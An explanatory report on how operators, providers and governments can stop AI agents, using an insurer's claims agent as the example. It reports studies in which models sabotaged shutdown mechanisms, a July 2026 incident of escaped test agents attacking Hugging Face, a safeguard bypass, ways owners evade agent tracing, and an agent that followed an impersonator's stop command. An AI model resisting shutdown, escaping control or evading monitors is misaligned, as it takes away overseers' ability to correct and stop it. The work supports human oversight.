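An alert about duplicate payments helps only if the supervisor can stop the agent. She has six ways to do so, which differ in the systems they need, the time they take and the work they leave running. The table's delays for keys and credentials come from figures published by Google, AWS and Microsoft or from researchers' measurements. The others are rough estimates for normal conditions.

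| Method | What has to work | Usual delay | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the orchestration program | The console and sign-in, or a direct login to the server | Seconds to minutes, until the current step ends | Tool calls already sent, queued jobs, sub-agents on other machines |
| Disable the model's API key | The AI lab's console and sign-in | 1 to 23 minutes for Google's keys | The program, any steps it has already planned, sub-agents with another key |
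| Revoke the agent's credentials | The identity provider or the cloud's permission system | Seconds to 90 minutes | Orders that other systems have accepted, sub-agents with their own accounts |
| Block its network | A login to the firewall or to the tunnel's connector machine | Seconds | The program, connections that take another route, orders already delivered |
| Terminate its server | The cloud's console, permission system and control plane | Minutes, or possibly hours in an outage like AWS's in October 2025 | Sub-agents and copies elsewhere, jobs at other companies |
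| Cut the power | Physical access to the machine | Immediate | Everything on other machines |

Disabling the model key stops an agent that needs a new decision before every action, but not a program that already has a list of 40 payments to make. Shutting down the connector stops new payments, but an agent that also answers customers through Microsoft Graph can keep sending emails, because that traffic doesn't use the tunnel. Many cloud deployments replace a lost server automatically, so the supervisor may have to turn off automatic replacement first. The insurer can cut the power only to its own machines, and Perez warns that a power cut may destroy or corrupt the logs that show what happened.

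When someone terminates a parent agent, the sub-agents it launched can keep running unseen. Reid and colleagues describe such a case and recommend that the stop signal pass down to the sub-agents, but operators can't assume that it will. *Airlock* (2026), a study of how to contain faults that spread between agents, examined Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to give each other tasks. A2A has no command to cancel every task, so the operator has to list the tasks and cancel them agent by agent, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed.

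If the supervisor has several ways to stop the agent, the order matters. Cutting off the payment route first limits the loss while she works on the rest. Revoking credentials next keeps copies of the agent from using them elsewhere. She can terminate the server last, after someone has copied its records.

### Cancelled runs that still act

Operators often build agents on a framework, a software library that runs the agent's loop and offers functions for approval, cancellation and time limits. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these functions in six frameworks: the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan took four rules from what the functions' names and documentation lead an operator to expect:

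- While a run waits for approval, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
- A rejected action never happens.
- An action happens only once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- After a cancellation or timeout, nothing further takes effect.

None of the six frameworks followed all the rules that applied to it. Their developers had never formally promised to follow them, and Khan leaves open whether each gap is a fault or a design choice. Khan ran the tests with small programs that had no AI model. Every "action" in these programs wrote an entry to a log, so Khan could see exactly when each action happened.

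In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread (a line of work beside the program's main one) completed its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The JavaScript version of LangGraph did the same even without a separate thread. The insurer's console could therefore show "cancelled" just before one more payment went out. The problem affects only actions already under way, and it is avoidable. When Khan tested tools written so that the framework could interrupt them, in three of the Python frameworks, they stopped properly.

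Approval requests had a different gap. CrewAI asks for a person's view only after a tool has run. The other five can ask beforehand, but the request pauses only its own branch of the work. Suppose the claims agent asks a handler to approve a payment and, in the same step, emails the customer that the money is on its way. The email goes out even if the handler says no. Khan tested this with 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request went ahead, and none of the 363 actions placed behind it did. An operator who knows about the gap can avoid it by placing every sensitive action behind its own approval.

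Khan then connected four AI models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that tend to produce such parallel plans. An action went ahead during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, ranging from 133 of 300 with GPT-4o to none with DeepSeek. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Khan chose the tasks to produce parallel plans and the models are no longer the latest. On a separate customer-service benchmark, the models mostly took sensitive actions one at a time. But when a task needed two sensitive actions, GPT-4o requested both in the same step in all 500 runs. The frameworks have this gap whichever model the operator uses.

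Other frameworks have similar shortcomings. According to *Airlock*, cancelling a run in Microsoft's older AutoGen lets some tools finish, and CrewAI has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and the number of steps. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets a stricter standard for the software around a model: after a stop, no tool may start, open approval requests must close, and sub-agents must stop. The harness built for that study mostly met this standard, but one stop test failed once in ten runs, and nobody found the cause.

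### Why the stop has to sit outside the agent

The agent did not resist in any of these failures. Perez argues that a stop must depend on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass, because operators cannot rely on instructions or training to make an agent stop.

In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish their task. The study covered 13 models and over 100,000 trials. Telling a model to allow the shutdown did not reliably help, and most models resisted more often when this instruction was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The researchers had designed the situations to provoke such behaviour. In a benchmark of more realistic situations, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16 per cent.

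Agents can also stop too readily. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez therefore wants a system outside the agent to check who is giving a stop command, confirm that the person has the authority to give it, and carry it out.

Real incidents suggest that such controls are often missing. Perez had two AI models classify about 1,400 reports of harm involving AI and kept 1,213 in the analysis. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nobody had stopped the system. Where the system was an agent and could in principle have been stopped, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop it rather than the legal authority. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging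 Face's own defences detected and stopped the attack before anyone there knew where it came from.

This argument is a reason for the insurer not to rely on a "stop" entry that the orchestration program reads before each step. Even without an intruder, an agent that can write and run code might remove the check. The connector, the identity provider and the payment system are outside the program, but they stay outside the agent's control only if its role lacks permission to start servers, change its own access or delete stop entries.

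Khan built a control of this kind, called SoundGate. A tool must get permission from SoundGate before it does anything with outside consequences. The gate holds actions that await approval and blocks rejected actions, repeats, and anything from a cancelled run, even if the request comes late from a leftover thread. With the gate in place, no action went through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. The gate added about one millisecond per action.

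This protection covers only tools connected to the gate. A developer might forget to connect one, so Khan also had the operating system block all network connections from the tools except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails visibly instead of bypassing the gate. The gate cannot recall a payment it has already released. The insurer could build the same checks into its payment system, which receives every order anyway.

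Some suppliers put the control on separate hardware from the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from the chip maker NVIDIA that confines each agent to an isolated part of its machine. If the agent tries to leave, the separate hardware can quarantine it.

### How long the insurer needs

Suppose the claims agent starts making five duplicate payments an hour, each of AUD 250, and the payment system accepts its Entra tokens after checking only the signature. The supervisor can disable the agent's Entra account or phone a technician to shut down the connector. The table assumes that the problem takes 15 minutes to notice and that the agent renewed its token just before the change took effect. The middle column also assumes that staff sign-in fails for 94 minutes from when the duplicate payments start, as long as console sign-in failed for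 many AWS customers in October 2025.

| Step (minutes) | Disable the account | Disable the account, sign-in down | Shut down the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Wait for sign-in to return | 0 | 79 | 0 |
| Sign in, or reach the technician | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Issue the command | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Wait for it to spread | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Let the remaining token expire | 90 | 90 | 0 |
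| Total | 115 | 194 | 21 |
| Duplicates paid by then | About 10 | About 16 | About 2 |

Stopping the agent through the connector takes 21 minutes whether or not Entra is working, as long as the technician can log in to the connector's machine without Entra. Otherwise, someone may have to walk over and unplug the machine.

The middle column describes an outage that affects people but not programs. If Entra also stopped issuing tokens to programs, the agent would lose access when its current token expired, at most 90 minutes into the outage. But it could get a new token as soon as the service returned, perhaps before the supervisor had signed in, and that token could work for up to another 90 minutes. She would need someone to shut down the connector or the program during the outage, while the agent was idle.

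Once the insurer uses the connector, noticing the problem takes 15 of the 21 minutes. An automatic trigger could therefore save most of the total, while a faster stop button would save little. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested such a trigger with AI agents attacking a test server. The researchers planted a false credential that no legitimate program should need, and the system cut off any agent that used it. It caught three agents between 39 and 59 seconds after serving them the credential, and refused their 58 later requests. The other agents kept their access because each agent had its own identity.

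In another run, the trap caught a legitimate agent that already had the correct key but chose the "leaked" one, and the system revoked its access. Monitors can also miss real problems. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of control software for robots, the monitor missed 38.7 per cent of rule violations. The insurer could let an automatic trigger pause payments, since a person can easily resume them, and leave permanent measures to the supervisor.

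### Permission that runs out

All these methods require someone to send a command. A lease, like those AWS's manager held on its machines, instead expires unless the agent renews it. The supervisor can stop the agent by refusing the next renewal, and the agent also stops if it loses contact with the service that renews the lease.

Suppose the insurer gives its agent a 15-minute lease and the agent renews it every five minutes. Each renewal sets the expiry time to 15 minutes from then. When contact fails, the agent therefore has between 10 and 15 minutes left, depending on how recently it renewed. An outage of less than 10 minutes never stops the agent, as long as it renews promptly afterwards. An outage of more than 15 minutes always stops it, and one between those limits stops it only if the lease expires before contact returns and the agent renews.

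The table compares this with a four-hour lease that the agent renews every hour, again for a 94-minute outage. It assumes that the outage also prevents renewals, that the agent handles 40 claims in an eight-hour day, and that a faulty agent makes five duplicate payments an hour.

| | 15-minute lease | 4-hour lease |
|---|---|---|
| Time the agent runs on without contact | 10 to 15 minutes | 3 to 4 hours |
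| During the 94-minute outage | It works for up to 15 minutes, then waits | It works throughout |
| Duplicates a faulty agent could pay | 1 or 2 | About 8 |
| Ordinary claims delayed | About 7 | None |

The four-hour lease keeps the insurer's service running through almost any short outage. But it is a poor way to stop an agent, because a faulty agent could make up to 20 more duplicate payments, worth AUD 5,000, after the supervisor refuses to renew the lease.

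The payment system has to check the lease itself, by its own clock, when it pays, just as it has to check its other limits. When a lease expires, that doesn't cancel jobs that other systems have already accepted. Zhu and Wang make the same point about credentials that an agent must keep renewing.

A lease doesn't detect misbehaviour either. If the service renews it automatically whenever the agent asks, a faulty agent with a good connection can keep running indefinitely. Perez discusses proposals to build a similar mechanism into the processors that run AI models, so that the processors stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews their authorisation. Perez argues that how well this would work depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence. The insurer could tie renewal to the checks it already makes, such as whether alerts are arriving and whether its two counts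 of payments agree.

### The dispute over failing closed

With a short lease, an agent that cannot renew its permission fails closed. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a proposed control system for agents, denies all of an agent's actions once the time since the agent's last successful check with a central authority exceeds a fixed limit. Otherwise, the agent could keep working under rules that its operator had since changed. Khan takes the same view of SoundGate. A tool that cannot reach the gate must not act, because otherwise an outage would let it bypass the control.

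The main objection to having agents stop when they lose contact is that a fault at one provider can stop every agent that depends on it, even those working properly. The proposal for EHV concedes that an attacker could exploit this. Someone who keeps the network jammed or corrupts the central authority's DNS entries can halt all agents in the affected area without breaking into any of them. The proposal recommends backup routes to the authority, which help only if they don't share a dependency with the main route.

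Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a robot freezes while holding something heavy. The design in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* fails closed if the robot's control software crashes, but the paper acknowledges that this may cause failures in time-critical work.

For the insurer's payments, waiting will almost certainly do a little harm, while continuing carries a small chance of greater harm. In the 94-minute outage, the short lease delays about seven claims by up to an hour and a half. It also prevents six or seven duplicate payments, worth about AUD 1,600, but only if the agent is faulty at the time. If the chance of that were 1 per cent, the lease would save an average of AUD 16 per outage. On these figures, an insurer that values prompt payment might reasonably let small claims continue.

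The calculation changes if the outage makes the agent go wrong. A slow payment system could lead the agent to send the same order again, and the chance of a fault would then be far above 1 per cent. The average also doesn't describe harm that money can't repair, such as disclosing medical details. The best answer therefore depends on the action, and a single rule for the whole agent will be too strict for some actions and too lax for others.

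### Different rules for different actions

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, blocks any ordinary action that it cannot confirm is authorised. The robot may still stop moving, release dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help, because its operator has approved these actions in advance. If the authorisation program crashes, the controller must not automatically carry out the model's last proposed action.

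A similar policy for the claims agent could look like this:

| Action | After the agent loses contact | When contact returns |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a policy | Allowed for an hour, up to a fixed number of records | Repeat if needed |
| Drafting a proposal or adding a note to a claim | Allowed, with the earlier version kept | Check whether anyone changed the claim meanwhile |
| Paying a claim or writing to a customer | Refused once the 15-minute lease expires | Find out whether an earlier attempt succeeded before trying again |
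| Withdrawing its own unpaid order or calling a person | Always allowed | Tell the supervisor |

SoundGate restricts only actions with outside consequences, so it doesn't limit reading. The table limits reading too, because an intruder could otherwise use the agent to copy customers' records.

The insurer also has to decide at which points in a claim the agent may stop. The agent can stop at any time before it sends a payment order and lose only a little work. Stopping is also safe once the payment system has confirmed the payment and the program has recorded it. Stopping between those points is risky because if the order times out, trying again could pay the claim twice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* illustrates this danger with a repeated purchase.

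Frameworks can also repeat completed actions when a stopped run resumes. Khan found that both versions of LangGraph repeated an action the agent had completed just before an approval pause, because the framework restarted that part of the program from its beginning. Three other frameworks kept a record of completed work and did not repeat it. According to *Airlock*, replaying a task in CrewAI also reruns every later task. The request numbers that guard against late approvals also help here, provided each payment keeps the same number across attempts.

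After a stop, the model also needs an accurate account of what happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a fault in which a stop closed an open approval request, and the software then told the model that someone had denied the request and not to retry. In the insurer's case, the agent might then drop a valid claim that no handler had rejected. The software should tell the model that the request closed before anyone made a decision.

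Industrial machines commonly have two kinds of stop for this reason. Perez cites a machinery standard that distinguishes cutting power immediately from a controlled stop, which cuts power only at the end. When its lease expires, an agent should make a controlled stop. It starts no new claims, takes a minute or two to confirm and record a payment it has already sent, and then halts. If the supervisor suspects an intruder, she should cut the agent off at once, even though someone will have to sort out the half-finished claims by hand.

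Restarting needs a rule as well. After a short outage, the lease service could renew the agent's permission automatically once the payment system has matched every order with a result. If the supervisor ordered the stop, only a person should be able to renew the permission. Otherwise, the agent could start again as soon as the connection returns.

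## Who else can switch an agent off, and what do law and contracts require?

Besides the supervisor, any provider that the claims agent needs can stop it, even when the insurer wants it to keep running. A provider might suspend the insurer's account, withdraw a product from all customers or carry out a government order.

Infrastructure providers' contracts usually let them suspend a customer. AWS's standard customer agreement lets AWS do so immediately on notice if the customer's use poses a security risk, may be fraudulent or could expose AWS to liability. Unlike an outage, a suspension affects one customer, so it doesn't appear on the provider's status page. It lasts until the two companies settle the matter.

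Otherwise, a suspension by a provider affects the insurer in the same way as an outage there. For example, if a CDN suspended the insurer over an unpaid bill, the supervisor would lose access but the agent would not.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released three days earlier. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The order, an export control directive, barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

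The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models kept working.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic therefore considers the bypass minor. This account comes from Anthropic, which has a strong interest in the matter, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared users could circumvent the safeguards.

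The models came back in stages. On 26 June, the government cleared Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. Customers who used Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had only a promise that it would return there as quickly as possible.

If the insurer had already moved its claims agent to Fable 5, the agent would have lost its model without warning early on Saturday morning, Sydney time. Staff could have switched it to another Anthropic model. Switching to another American lab's newest model might not have worked, even if the two labs shared no supplier, because the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

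Fable 5 also behaved a little differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. Some steps of an agent that writes software could therefore run on a model that its operator had not tested for that work.

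In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks might let a lab obey a similar order without cutting off everyone.

### Tracing a harmful agent to its owner

The power to cut off a customer can also protect people from somebody else's agent. A company under attack sees an agent's requests but usually can't tell who runs it. The AI lab can link every model call to a customer's account, but it can't see what the agent does with the answers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies investigated separately. They identified the source only when they connected their findings, according to Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*

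Chocron and colleagues propose a way to bring the two sets of records together:

1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. For example, it could put the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message.
2. The agent sends the text to its model as part of its next request.
3. The authority gives the lab the marker and a narrow time window.
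4. The lab searches its logs for the marker and finds the account. It can then warn the owner, slow the agent down or suspend it.

When the owner did nothing to hide the agent, the search found every reference code the researchers had planted in a conversation. An owner who wants to hide the agent can have another program rephrase everything it reads, which destroys the code. So the researchers also tested markers made of properties the agent needs for its task, such as a certain topic combined with a certain tone.

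They planted five properties in each conversation and counted three matches as a hit. The search found 96.4 per cent of the marked conversations, and 83.1 per cent after rephrasing. It found only 19.2 per cent when the owner knew the full list of possible properties and rewrote each one. However, in a related test with nine properties, such rewriting removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages, and an agent may need those to do its work.

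Some matches are false, so a lab cannot simply suspend every account it finds, and someone has to examine the matches before it acts. At the five-property setting, 1.5 per cent of unmarked conversations also matched. If the lab had handled 10,000 conversations in the time window, about 150 unmarked ones would match. A stricter setting, with nine properties and six required matches, reduces this to about 20 and still finds 79 per cent of the marked conversations.

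Having few labs makes this kind of tracing easier, because an authority that doesn't know which model an agent uses may have to ask each one. The method could also help with an ownerless agent, such as one still running after the company that launched it has closed. The lab can suspend the account without finding anyone who knows about the agent. An API router complicates this, because the lab may see only the router's account, and suspending that account would cut off all the router's customers.

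Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI worldwide. One measure they list would deliberately increase concentration by gathering AI chips in a small number of registered data centres. For emergencies, they suggest strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms, to make it harder for an AI system that has escaped control to rent computers or earn money.

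Barnett and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers. The options they list for further research include switching off parts of the electricity grid, which would itself do serious harm.

### When the power is misused or out of reach

In June, a single letter to one company led to the removal of a model that, by Anthropic's account, was available to hundreds of millions of people. A provider can also make a mistake about a single customer, as the false matches show. An attacker with the insurer's stolen API key could send abusive requests until the lab suspended the account, which would also stop the insurer's own agent. A government could press a provider to drop a customer for political reasons, and that customer would have fewer alternatives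 if there were few providers.

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts. It argued that the June order did not meet this standard. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) similarly describes the regulatory environment for AI companies as ad hoc.

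The benefits and harms of being able to switch agents off come largely from different uses of that power. Tracing an agent and suspending its account protects its victims and affects one customer, while withdrawing a model affects every customer who uses it, including those who have done nothing wrong. A rule that readily allowed tracing and suspension, but required strong evidence and a quick appeal for withdrawing a model, would keep much of the protection with less harm.

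Neither use covers every agent. Chocron and colleagues leave out agents whose owners run the model on their own machines, because no lab logs those agents' requests. A cloud company can still shut down a rented server, but an owner with a downloaded model and their own hardware needs little more than electricity and an internet connection. Some sophisticated attackers still use hosted models. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets.

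### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would give the government explicit power to order shutdowns. The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse.

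The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers the system to others, for example through an API.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

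The Department of Homeland Security could change these definitions every year. The companies would have to be able to stop their model from answering requests, suspend a single account and shut down the whole system. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

The department could order a company to act once it had determined that such an incident had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

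- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- The system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

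The insurer would be far below the thresholds, and it does not offer its agent to others. But an order to its AI lab could stop the claims agent, and the insurer could not use the appeal procedure because only the company that receives the order can. The lab would have to tell its customers about the order as soon as practicable, which might be after the model had stopped. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about business continuity. Under the bill, the department would consider milder measures when it writes the rules, such as slowing a model down or moving dependent work to an earlier version.

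The bill would not cover identity providers, CDNs or tunnel providers for those services. Microsoft might qualify because it sells AI models, but the duties would apply to the models, not to Entra ID. The bill also doesn't require an operator's own stop command to work. It would not help an insurer whose supervisor could not sign in, unless the harm was great enough for the department to step in.

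The bill may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the attack began in such a test, with an unreleased model. The June withdrawal falls outside the bill because a report that someone has bypassed a safeguard is not on its list of incidents. The government could still use export controls in such a case, because the bill does not limit them.

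### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU has passed a law that requires a way to stop some AI systems, but the requirement does not apply yet. *Article 14* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to ignore or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

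The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed it, citing delays in the technical standards companies need to comply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machines. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

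The insurer's agent probably would not count as high-risk. The Act's list includes AI that assesses risks or sets prices for people's life and health insurance, but not AI that settles household claims. If the insurer used a similar agent to price health insurance in the EU, Article 14 would apply. Because the insurer built the agent itself, it would have the developer's duties as well as the user's.

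Article 14 requires oversight to be effective while the system is in use, and in proportion to its risks and autonomy. A regulator could reasonably argue that a dangerous system therefore needs a stop button that still works when a single provider fails. But the article covers the design of the system and does not mention the outside companies that carry a stop command, so a button that works on an ordinary day but fails during a CDN outage might satisfy it. The coming standards may settle the question.

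Identity, CDN and tunnel providers have no duties under Article 14, but Article 25 requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies whose tools or services it builds into the system. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the developer needs to comply with the Act. A sign-in service for the stop console might fall under this rule, though the Act does not explicitly cover it.

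### Rules for suppliers to finance

Financial law deals with outside providers more directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, most insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers almost any digital service that a firm buys on a continuing basis, which would include sign-in, content delivery, tunnels and AI models.

DORA makes each firm keep a register of its contracts for such services and consider whether it relies too heavily on one supplier. The contracts must describe the service levels, where the supplier works and the customer's rights to end the agreement. Stricter terms apply when the service supports a critical or important function, and the firm then needs a right to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving it. DORA therefore affects even a small tunnel provider, but only through its customers' contracts.

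European regulators directly oversee only the suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Cloudflare, Okta, OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. The regulators can inspect a designated company and recommend changes. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend their use of the company's service until the company has dealt with the risks. An authority could therefore shut down an insurer's agent by ordering the insurer to suspend its use of the cloud the agent runs on.

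DORA aims mainly to keep financial services running. It also requires firms to have plans for containing incidents, and an insurer could reasonably count an agent that keeps making wrong payments as an incident. But it does not specifically require a stop command that works during a provider's outage.

Under the UK's regime for critical third parties, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then map the resources and other suppliers behind those services, test how it would cope with serious disruption, and report major incidents to regulators and affected customers. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated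 any.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach identity, CDN and tunnel providers? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Large AI companies that sell access to their systems | Not for those services | A bill, in committee in late November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Developers of high-risk AI systems | No | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
| DORA (EU) | Financial firms, and suppliers that regulators designate | Through customers' contracts, and directly if designated | 17 January 2025 |
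| Critical third parties regime (UK) | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Only if designated | 1 January 2025 |

An insurer that does business only in Australia is outside all four. Under CPS 230, a standard from the Australian regulator APRA, it must keep a register of its important service providers and manage the risks they bring.

### What the contracts promise

Most operators depend on their contracts for any further protection. In a typical cloud contract, the provider promises a level of availability and gives the customer a credit if it falls short. AWS promises that a single virtual server will be available 99.5 per cent of the time each month. If availability falls below 99 per cent but not below 95, AWS credits the customer 30 per cent of that server's monthly charge.

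Suppose the insurer's server costs AUD 150 a month and loses its connection for 15 hours. Its availability for a 31-day month is 98 per cent, so the credit is AUD 45, less than a fifth of one duplicate payment, and the customer has to claim it.

The definition of "available" matters more than the amount. AWS counts a server as unavailable when it has no external connection. In the outage of October 2025, the insurer's server could have stayed connected while orders to shut it down had no effect. AWS would then have counted the server as available all night and owed the insurer nothing for it. The promise covers the data plane but not the control plane, which the supervisor needs to shut the server down.

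Disclaimers limit any further claim. Under AWS's standard agreement, its total liability is generally no more than the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For the insurer's server, that would be AUD 1,800, however many wrong payments the agent made. Some preview products, such as Anthropic's tunnel, come with no promise. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a small insurer usually has to accept the standard ones.

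Many providers also publish a table or diagram that divides responsibilities between them and their customers. In AWS's version, AWS protects the buildings, machines and network, and the customer looks after its data, its software and the permissions it grants. For the claims agent, AWS has to keep the permission system working, while the insurer has to decide what the agent may do and know how to withdraw its permissions. Each table or diagram covers only one provider's service, but the supervisor's stop command passes through several companies. The command can fail to arrive even if every company meets its own obligations, and only the insurer is in a position to check the whole route.

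To do this, it needs to know its suppliers' suppliers. Under EU data protection law, a company that handles personal data for a customer must tell the customer before it adds or replaces a subcontractor that will handle the data, so the customer can object. Many providers publish a list of these subcontractors. But a service can depend on a company that handles no personal data. If the feature-flag supplier that disrupted WorkOS's sign-ins received none, it would not have to appear on such a list.

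DORA's subcontracting rules are stricter for critical or important functions. The contract must require the supplier to give advance notice of major changes to its subcontractors, and the financial firm can end the contract if the supplier makes a change despite the firm's objection. An insurer that does not class small household claims as a critical or important function would not have this right for its claims agent.

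## How can an operator reduce this reliance, and what does it cost?

The insurer cannot build its own cloud, worldwide network and AI lab, so it will continue to depend on providers. But it can change which providers it needs to stop the agent. The least expensive first step is to review the stop path, which mainly takes staff time.

### The dependency review

1. List every provider on the stop path. Follow the command from the supervisor's desk to the payment system, and include small things such as the web page that holds the emergency instructions.
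2. Ask each provider about its own suppliers. AWS's *Multi-Region fundamental 3* advises customers to find out whether a supplier uses the same AWS region as they do and, if so, whether it is as resilient as they need. The insurer should also ask what happens to existing sessions and to revocations during an outage.
3. Mark every component that appears more than once.
4. Decide what must survive. AWS's *How to plan your access model* suggests picking out the accounts that staff must be able to reach in an emergency, then creating two roles for them, one that can only read and one that can operate. The insurer might decide that staff must always be able to read the payment log, stop payments and phone a technician. Settling claims can wait.
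5. Test the result.

An emergency plan can have a hidden dependency. In AWS's *Emergency failover process*, which covers a failure of AWS's single sign-on service, an administrator changes a setting at the company's identity provider. Staff then ask for access by email, Slack or another channel. At the insurer, Microsoft supplies both the identity provider and the email, so one Microsoft outage could block both steps.

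*Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists six apparently unrelated failures between 12 and 17 November 2026, at organisations including Microsoft, Workday and JPMorgan Chase. Kerravala argues that organisations should plan for the loss of a whole service, not just a server or a data centre. The insurer can rehearse such a loss on paper by crossing out one company at a time and checking whether the supervisor could still stop payments.

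Without Microsoft, the insurer would lose the console's sign-in, the approvals in Teams and the email alerts. The technician might also be unable to log in to the connector's machine. The table shows what the insurer could change.

| Weak point | Change | New risk or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Entra ID signs in both the supervisor and the technician | A local account on the connector's machine, with its password in a safe | Someone could steal the password |
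| The console is behind the CDN | A second address that works only from the office network | Staff must be in the office, and the CDN no longer filters this traffic |
| Only AWS can shut down the agent's server | A gate in the payment system that staff can close by hand | Closing it by mistake delays valid claims |
| Alerts and approvals both go through Microsoft | Phone alerts from another company, and an approval page on the insurer's own network | Two more systems to maintain |
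| The agent needs Anthropic's model | Claims handlers settle urgent claims themselves | Slower payments |
| The instructions are on a page that requires sign-in | A printed copy | It goes out of date |

### Break-glass accounts

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts for Entra ID. They should exist only in Entra, so that they don't rely on another identity system, and should use a different sign-in method from other administrators' accounts. If staff normally confirm a sign-in with a phone app, for example, the emergency accounts could use physical security keys kept in fireproof safes in separate places.

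The accounts hold the highest administrator role permanently, because in an emergency there may be nobody to approve or activate it. The company also exempts them from rules that block or restrict sign-in. A thief who can use one gets full control of the company's accounts without facing those rules. Microsoft therefore tells customers to set an alert for every use and review each use afterwards. It also tells them to check that the accounts work and review who may use them at least every 90 days.

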